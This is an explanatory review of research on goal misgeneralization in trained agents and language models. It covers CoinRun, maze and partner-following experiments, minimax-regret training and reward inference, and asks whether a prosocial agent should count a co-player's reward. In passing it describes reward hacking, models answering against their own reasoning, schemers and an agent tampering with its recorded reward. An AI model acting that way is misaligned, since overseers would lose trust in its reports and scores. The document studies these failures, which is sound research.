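Turner expects training to strengthen whatever accompanied reward, which need not include an interest in what the designers meant to reward. Researchers can test this in small games by training an agent with a correct reward function, then changing the environment so that the reward is somewhere else. In the best-known experiments, agents mostly kept doing what had earned reward before the change. If they had gone after the reward in its new place, a co-player's reward function would be a good guide to what it pursues.

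### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that a reinforcement learning agent's goal has misgeneralized when the environment changes after training and the agent gets little reward because it still acts capably but appears to be maximizing a different reward function. To distinguish this from a failure of capability, they check whether the pursuit of some goal explains the agent's movements better than a fixed rule does.

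Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system and also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call this part of the definition provisional.

The definitions classify an agent differently if it pursues the wrong goal and couldn't have achieved the right one. Suppose the eastbound Clean Up co-player moves to a map where the apples grow behind a kind of barrier it never learned to cross. It heads competently for the eastern edge and gets no reward. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the co-player acts as if it has a goal and gets little reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it isn't if the co-player would need a lot of training to learn to cross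 the barrier.

Both definitions require that two goals be indistinguishable during training, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. In its example, an agent learns to label computer code from labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and these differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

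When training rewards don't distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the substitute if it depends on simpler features or if they can make progress on it more often.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies. The policy seemed to have learned to move right, although the critic's predictions fit a slightly different goal.

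The agent did pick up some coins. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it apparently got its coins by running into them by chance.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that such an agent may not register the coin at all. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next action whenever it was uncertain. It asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin. They then trained two other policies on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask. The policy that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the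 coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation of the scene asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

This evidence is indirect, since a policy can fail to use information it has. If Trinh and colleagues are right, though, the agent has no concept of a coin, so it isn't choosing the end of the level over the coin.

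In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse earned reward during training for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, an agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its location. The agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow objects or diagonal lines, because the training object was both.

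In the remaining game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

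A language model can be drawn to keys for a different reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid with two equally good paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The key systematically influenced which path the agent took. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and the instructions in its prompt didn't fully override this association.

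### An agent that followed its partner

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could learn a new task by watching a co-player do it. The agent moves around a simulated landscape and must visit several coloured spheres in a repeating order that it isn't told. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the correct next sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so the chance of guessing a correct order is 1 in 3 with four spheres and 1 in 12 with five.

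In training, the agent was often accompanied by a scripted expert that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent got no reward for following the expert, but it was also trained to predict the expert's position, which taught it to pay attention to the expert. Agents trained without an expert learned to stay away from the spheres.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent gained from the expert with

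CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the three A's are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 0 alone, E with the expert throughout, and E/2 with the expert for half the time, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order after the expert leaves gets 1, and an agent that doesn't use the expert gets 0.

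In a simple world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then towards 1 as it learned to remember what the expert had shown it. With more training it fell back towards 0, because the agent had learned to find the order by trying the spheres itself. For more complex worlds, the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that the measure stayed between 0.75 and 0.85. In 1,000 trials where either direction would have earned reward, the resulting agent always went round in the direction it had been shown. But when the expert showed it a wrong order and left, it repeated that order.

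Shah and colleagues replaced this agent's expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next and never left. In 100 episodes with five spheres, the agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Doing nothing would usually have given it a total reward of 0 or 1.

The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. Gwern's lever-pulling network, which also had a memory and could observe its rewards, changed its behavior when the rewards stopped, but this agent didn't. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so following one had rarely led to a penalty, and it had little chance to learn that a penalty could mean its partner was wrong. The version that learned to test the spheres for itself might have done better.

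The spheres, obstacles and reward function were of the same kind as before. The important change was the partner's behaviour, which was enough to make a skill that had earned reward lose it instead. Other multi-agent researchers also treat a new partner as a new situation. *MetaMind* (2026) reports tests that replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separate training run. Its proposed system adapted better than others after a small amount of further training, though the tests measured how well the team coordinated, not what its members were pursuing.

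This weakens the case for treating reward as payoff even for a co-player that stays in its training environment, where the case is strongest. When a prosocial agent joins a co-player that trained with other partners, the co-player's environment changes even if the map stays the same.

### Whether more varied training is enough

One objection is that these agents failed because their training was too narrow, and good evidence supports it. A mouse that has only ever found cheese in one corner has no reason to look elsewhere, and the designers could have moved the cheese. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, CoinRun agents missed it far less often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues got similar results by varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level, after which the agent could find it anywhere.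 Their shield-collecting agent also stopped overvaluing shields when its training episodes lasted 100 steps instead of 25, because it then practiced playing with no monsters left.

But the variety has to include where the reward is placed. The computer-generated CoinRun levels already had widely varied layouts, and the agent learned to handle new ones without learning to look for the coin. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

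Designers also have to know which features to vary. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants for a user who likes to meet friends there. The assistant could have learned to arrange meetings in restaurants or to arrange them however the user prefers, and nothing in its training would show the difference. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of including a pandemic, and of everything else that stayed the same throughout training. In a real case of an overlooked feature, a program that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

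An agent can also bring about the new situation itself, without anyone moving objects or changing the rules. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

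Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training their agent with a wider range of partners, including some that are unreliable and some with different aims. Such training would probably have helped against the anti-expert, because the agent would have had to learn whom to follow.

The objection is right about the cause of these failures. But if an agent's goal depends on the situations it trained in as well as on its reward function, then knowing the reward function isn't enough to tell what the agent will pursue.

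### Training on the situations where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), studies a way to find the important situations automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue a substitute goal perfectly on it and still do badly on the true goal. For a mouse that might be heading for the corner rather than the cheese, a maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing.

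Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is at most ε, training could stop at this policy.

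If the share of distinguishing levels rises to β after training, and the policy loses more than C on each of them, its average loss is more than βC. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, and the policy loses more than 0.9 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.9. The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but doesn't imply that training will produce it.

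The alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high:

regret = best return possible in the level − return the agent gets

The agent tries to minimize its worst-case regret, an objective known as minimax regret. If it ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, until ignoring it no longer works.

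The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret loses at most ε on average over any mix of the available levels. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the best worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on average over any mix of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a weaker version for agents that see only part of the level.

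The researchers trained agents in three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy, such as going to the corner, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys games and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

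The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination succeeded in all three games at every share above zero. It used an adversary that could edit levels as well as reuse them, and an exact calculation of the best possible return, which designers of realistic environments would rarely have.

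Without that calculation, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return in a level with its best previous return there. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one because it keeps collecting keys instead. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0 but its real regret is 2, so the adversary has no reason to choose that level again.

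The theorem also assumes that the reward function is correct on distinguishing levels and that the adversary can produce such levels. When training included no distinguishing levels, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create some. For the agent that followed its partner, the adversary would have to be able to choose an anti-expert as the partner. Designers wouldn't have to know in advance that anti-experts cause trouble, but their simulator would have to be able to include one.

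### Language models with a correct reward

Language models can fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them where the correct answer was always option A. The reward was for choosing the correct option in the required format, so it was never wrong. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same questions with the options shuffled, then tested every copy on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

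Many of the models had learned to choose option A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, got 67% of questions right after training on shuffled options. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, close to the 25% expected by chance.

The models often worked out the correct answer in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway, so they had not simply forgotten how to do the mathematics. The table shows how often a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong, as judged by another language model. "Retrained" models had 200 further training steps with shuffled options.

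| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with answer at A | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave lower rates, such as 19% instead of 66% for Qwen2.5-3B. Even so, the results are unusually direct evidence for the condition Shah and colleagues add to the definition, because a model that has just worked out the right answer can clearly find it.

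The habit of choosing A also spread to questions on other subjects, where Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 72–80% of the time. In two of its three runs, it still chose A on about 84% of these questions after retraining. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, so size alone doesn't explain which models pick up the habit. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

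In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately prepared a small model to fail in a more extreme way. They first trained it to answer as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions differ only in their labels. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero.

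The rewarded training included no B questions. Training reinforced Alice because Alice did better on A questions, and Alice's refusals on B questions were part of the same policy. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model with a fixed set of policies, that such training concentrates on the policies that get the most reward on the training tasks, however they behave on other tasks. They present the experiment as an existence proof and don't expect natural failures to look much like it.

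### How common the failure is

Shah and colleagues also warn that their examples are little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, because they designed many of them to show it. The same limitation applies to experiments that moved the coin in CoinRun or always put the correct answer at A. These experiments show that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee the matching goal, but we can't use them to estimate how many trained agents have a different one.

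In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, each object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object and the other 96 on two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

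The agents' choices between objects were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually go to the object with the higher score. This was right for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so which feature matters more seems to depend on details such as the network and the objects. They trained each agent only once, and used one type of network and one type of maze throughout.

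Agents that had trained on one object and then another often remained attracted to features of the first, even if the second lacked those features and only the second had earned reward since the switch. A co-player can therefore still pursue something from earlier training that its current reward function leaves out. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. They fitted it only to agents that had trained on one object, but it could also predict the choices of agents that had trained on two. This suggests that a co-player's training history could reveal more about its goals than its latest reward function does.

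Even this study doesn't give a failure rate, because it measured which objects agents preferred in mazes designed to make them choose. Shah and colleagues suggest varying features after training that were fixed during it, and counting how many lead to goal misgeneralization. The agent that followed its partner is one of the few examples that nobody designed to fail. Bhoopchand and colleagues had built it to imitate, and came across the problem when they showed it a wrong demonstration to check that it was learning from its partner.

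## Whether a trained agent has one goal that could be counted

If a co-player's reward doesn't reliably indicate what it pursues, a prosocial agent could count the co-player's progress towards its learned goal instead of its reward. For the eastbound co-player in Clean Up, that would mean counting steps east and ignoring apples. This works only if a trained agent has a definite goal and someone can find out what it is.

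### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal in some setting if an observer can view its behaviour there as doing a task well. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth exists about whether a system is goal-directed. On this view, an observer can only judge how well the description fits the system's behaviour.

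A model can easily have a goal in this sense. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question. This description predicts the model's behaviour well, but few people would think that answering the question benefits the model.

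A learned goal can also be a compromise between the goals that fitted training. On longer episodes, the shield-collecting agent's behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. To count this goal, a prosocial agent would need to know how many apples a shield is worth to its co-player, which the definition doesn't specify.

### The agents-and-devices test

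Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system move around and compares explanations of it as a device with explanations of it as an agent. A device reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule, such as turning right at every wall. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

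The observer starts with a list of possible goals R and possible devices d, and gives each a prior probability η. The next step is to work out how probable the observed trajectory τ would be under each of them. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, an agent takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε. Adding up the goals and the devices, each weighted by its prior, gives

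p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)]

The same rule gives a probability for each goal, assuming that the system is an agent:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system goes straight to a magenta balloon. This trajectory is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.999.

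The formula for goals also shows why a new map can be informative. Suppose an observer thinks the eastbound co-player is equally likely to be going east or going after apples, and assumes it makes a wrong move 10% of the time, choosing equally among the three wrong directions. On the training map, with the apples due east, both goals lead to the same expected moves, so watching longer doesn't change the odds. On a new map with the apples due west, each step east has a probability of 0.9 if the co-player is going east and 0.033 if it is going after apples. After two steps east, going east is 729 times as likely as going after apples.

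Langosco and colleagues, whose definition of goal misgeneralization relies on this test, tried it on a 20-by-20 grid where every accessible square was a possible goal.

| Behaviour | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start, unless it comes across a path it has memorized (capability failure) | 0.0674 |
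| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The test clearly separates competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a breakdown. It has only two categories, agent and device, so random movement counts as a device. But Langosco and colleagues generated these trajectories with simple rules, such as taking the shortest path to a fixed square, rather than with trained networks. The figures therefore show that the test works on behaviour whose explanation was already known. They also say that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the framework. This last limit is serious for anyone who wants to use the test on a co-player.

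The choice of prior can determine whether a system is classed as an agent or a device. One system in Orseau and colleagues' grid headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, this trajectory is about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. If the observer allows occasional changes, the same trajectory is far more probable for an agent.

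### A critic and a policy that disagree

A designer with access to a co-player's network might skip this kind of inference and treat the critic's predicted return as a measure of how good the co-player finds its situation. A prosocial agent could then try to raise that number. An experiment with CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run past the coin, shows how this could go wrong.

Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted a much higher return at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. During training the coin had always been next to the end wall, so the critic had apparently learned to associate the wall with reward.

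The reward function was about the coin, but the critic's predictions favoured the wall. To see whether the policy was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. If the policy had shared the critic's goal, the agent should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran straight through and kept going right.

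Although the policy and the critic shared most of their layers, training optimizes them for different tasks. Both can perform well on the training levels while responding to different features, so their outputs need not be consistent on a level unlike any used in training.

A prosocial agent that treats value estimates as a co-player's preferences could therefore block what the co-player is trying to do. Suppose the agent could make the end wall in CoinRun solid. If it relied on the critic's prediction, it would hold the co-player at the wall, where the prediction is highest, while the co-player's policy kept trying to move right. Value estimates are better evidence of what an agent pursues if the agent uses them to choose its actions, as AlphaZero does in its search and the CoinRun agent does not.

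### Goals inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside the policy. They studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the upper right corner. They then examined about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the mouse had to choose at a junction between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

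The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice wasn't simply random. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. Walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to how far the mouse has to walk, so this effect is odd for an agent that pursues both the cheese and the corner and weighs up the effort. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that the sight of nearby cheese activates one of them.

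One could also describe this as a single goal of reaching the cheese if it is close in a straight line and otherwise heading for the corner. On the behavioural reading, both descriptions are legitimate, but they have different implications for a prosocial agent. Suppose the agent moves the cheese closer to a mouse that was heading for the corner, and the mouse turns round and eats it. The mouse has achieved its goal if it has a single conditional one, but if it has two goals, the agent has interrupted one and triggered the other.

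Mini and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers appear where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

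This is stronger evidence of a goal than the behavioural reading requires, because the network represents where the cheese is and that representation affects where the mouse goes. But the goal isn't stored in one place. Moving the actual cheese influenced the mouse more than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must track it too. Subtracting the activity that cheese normally causes made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. Adding the activity associated with the corner did have an effect, while subtracting it did not. If the network stored the importance of cheese as a single number, one would expect to be able to raise it as well as lower it.

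### A language model with a mistaken map

An agent that fails to reach something may not be pursuing it, or may be wrong about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an attempt to tell these cases apart. The researchers told gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid written as text. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity.

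The probe's reconstructions got about 70% of squares right and placed the model and its goal roughly in the correct positions, but they often missed walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of this is probably chance, since at least one of the four moves is right on any grid. Still, the result suggests that many of the model's errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

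Reading a map out of a network doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves. When the researchers altered a single layer at the points in the text where the probe took its readings, the model's moves didn't change. To change them, they had to alter all the layers at once, and at other points in the text. An observer could also get a different picture of what the model represents depending on when they looked. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe became better at predicting the next move.

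The researchers knew the intended goal in this study because they wrote it in the prompt. A different prompt could have given the same model a different goal, so a language model's goal may last only as long as its current task.

### The objection that goals can't be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be happy to have it later. One can always divide a goal more finely, and past behaviour will usually fit many of the finer versions.

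Other agents make the problem worse. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for cheese that they can smell but not see. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Formal measures of goal-directedness mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect the agent's utility. That assumption fails for a prosocial agent, because its aim is to affect how well its co-player does.

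Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks don't encode goals directly, but they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. Mini and colleagues found activity in the maze network that tracked the cheese and affected the mouse's choices, which also counts against a general conclusion.

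The argument about finer and finer goals is harder to answer, but it also applies to people, and it doesn't make every description equally good. For example, "the agent goes to the wall" and "the agent goes right" predict different behaviour at a permeable wall, and the first is wrong about the CoinRun policy. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses how far a system can be seen as optimizing any goal, not which goal it is optimizing. That may be enough to identify agents that need watching, but a prosocial agent has to know which goal to count.

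### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The result would be useful to a prosocial agent, because a reward function assigns amounts and so includes exchange rates between apples and shields. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour doesn't settle what the reward is. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, since it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Rescaling a reward doesn't change what an agent does. And two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour elsewhere.

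More experiments can solve only the last of these problems. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y, another square on the way, is rewarding too, but less so. Moving the walls reveals that the agent values y, and after a further change it chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

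Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could design any environment would need only a few to estimate an agent's reward function. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs, then has it choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches to the gamble give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1, much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments, because each one can test many states at once. Real experimenters have less freedom. In a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for some state, on a scale where the highest reward was 10.

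Watching an agent for longer in one environment can't replace watching it in different ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. Ambiguity remains partly because only the average reward for an action matters when its result is uncertain. For example, in the version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean fail, the four rewards in this table would lead to exactly the same behaviour, so a co-player's behaviour wouldn't show which of them it had.

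| Reward if cleaning succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average when half of attempts fail | Average when all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | −8 | 1 | 10 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | −8 |

In a version where cleaning always works, the same four rewards range from strongly favoring cleaning to strongly discouraging it. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For many kinds of data, the inferred reward could have any average value for actions whose consequences differ in the new environment. The result holds only if the reward can depend on what an action leads to, and not just on the situation and the action.

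Even a careful inference from a co-player's past games may not hold when the co-player plays with a prosocial agent, because a new partner can change the consequences of the co-player's actions.

### What varied environments leave open

Testing agents in more varied environments is still the best reply to much of this. The permeable wall made it possible to tell apart two goals that had looked identical on every ordinary level. Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently, which suggests that a trained agent can have preferences stable enough to be counted, at least within a limited set of mazes.

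No environment reveals the scale of an agent's reward, so replacing reward with the learned goal doesn't help a prosocial agent decide how much of its own reward to give up to increase its co-player's.

Inferring an agent's goal also requires an assumption about how that goal leads to its actions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally and that the experimenter knows its discount factor. If the agent in their example discounted by 0.8 per step instead of 0.9, its choice would only show that y is worth at least 21% as much as x. The agent could behave the same way because it strongly likes y or because it is very impatient.

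This problem is very general. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that there is no unique way to split a policy into a reward function and a method of planning, a result quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The eastbound co-player may want to go east and choose the best actions for doing so, or it may want to avoid going east and always choose the worst actions for that. Both explanations predict the same moves on every possible map, so varying the map can't show which is correct. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either, because it can't distinguish the true split from others that would be disastrous to act on. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that finding the true split requires assumptions about what counts as a preference, which observation alone cannot supply.

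Besides observing a trained network's behaviour, researchers know how it was trained and can edit its activity to see what changes. This evidence makes it reasonable to dismiss the possibility that an agent always does the opposite of what it wants. Ordinary mistakes are harder to interpret. When gpt-oss-20b played on grids with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This attraction could be a minor goal alongside the one in its prompt, or a distraction from that goal. A prosocial agent would leave keys within the model's reach if it considered the attraction a goal, and clear them away if it considered it a distraction.

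## What a prosocial agent weights when it counts a reward

When a prosocial agent counts a co-player's reward, it uses a score on the objective the designers wrote. Shah and colleagues distinguish this objective from what the designers want and from the co-player's own goal. The score may also measure either of these, depending on the kind of co-player.

### Four kinds of co-player

| Co-player | Its own goal | The written objective | The designers' wish |
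|---|---|---|---|
| Its learned goal matches the reward | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked if the reward function is sound |
| Its goal has misgeneralized | Tracked only where the goal and the reward happen to coincide | Tracked | Tracked if the reward function is sound |
| It seeks reward | Tracked if the counted number is the one it wants | Tracked unless it tampers with the record | Tracked until it finds a flaw to exploit |
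| It games the specification | Usually tracked | Tracked | Not tracked |

The simplest case is a Clean Up player that pursues apples on every map. Each apple it eats achieves its goal, earns reward and satisfies designers who wanted apples eaten. A prosocial agent that counts this reward is counting something the player pursues, but it still has to decide how much an apple should count relative to its own reward, since rewards have no natural scale.

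When the co-player's goal is to go east, its reward measures only how well things are going for its designers. A prosocial agent that puts apples in the co-player's path serves those designers but doesn't help the co-player go east.

Counting a co-player's reward is easiest to justify when the co-player seeks reward, and the evidence so far suggests this only of language models. Even then, if the prosocial agent adds a private estimate of that reward to its own objective, the co-player gains nothing unless its actual grader gives it a higher score. A schemer wants even that score only as a means to something else. If a co-player changes its recorded reward from 1 to 100, an agent that reads the record will count a gain of 99, although the written rule assigned no such reward.

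The boat that circled the same green blocks instead of finishing its race is an example of a co-player that games its specification. An agent that counts the boat's reward has a reason to keep other boats out of its way, which helps the boat do what it has learned to do but doesn't help it finish the race.

These failures can also occur together. Suppose someone moves the blocks and the boat keeps circling where they used to be, occasionally hitting one that has drifted into its path. The hit doesn't advance the boat's own goal or the designers' goal of a finished race, so a prosocial agent that counts the reward for it is counting only a score on a formula.

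### When nobody computes a reward

Research games usually keep issuing rewards after training, but deployed systems often run without a reward function. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, suggests training video-game characters in advance, so that they only apply what they have learned while people play. A prosocial agent that met such a character would have no reward to read, so it would have to supply a reward function itself.

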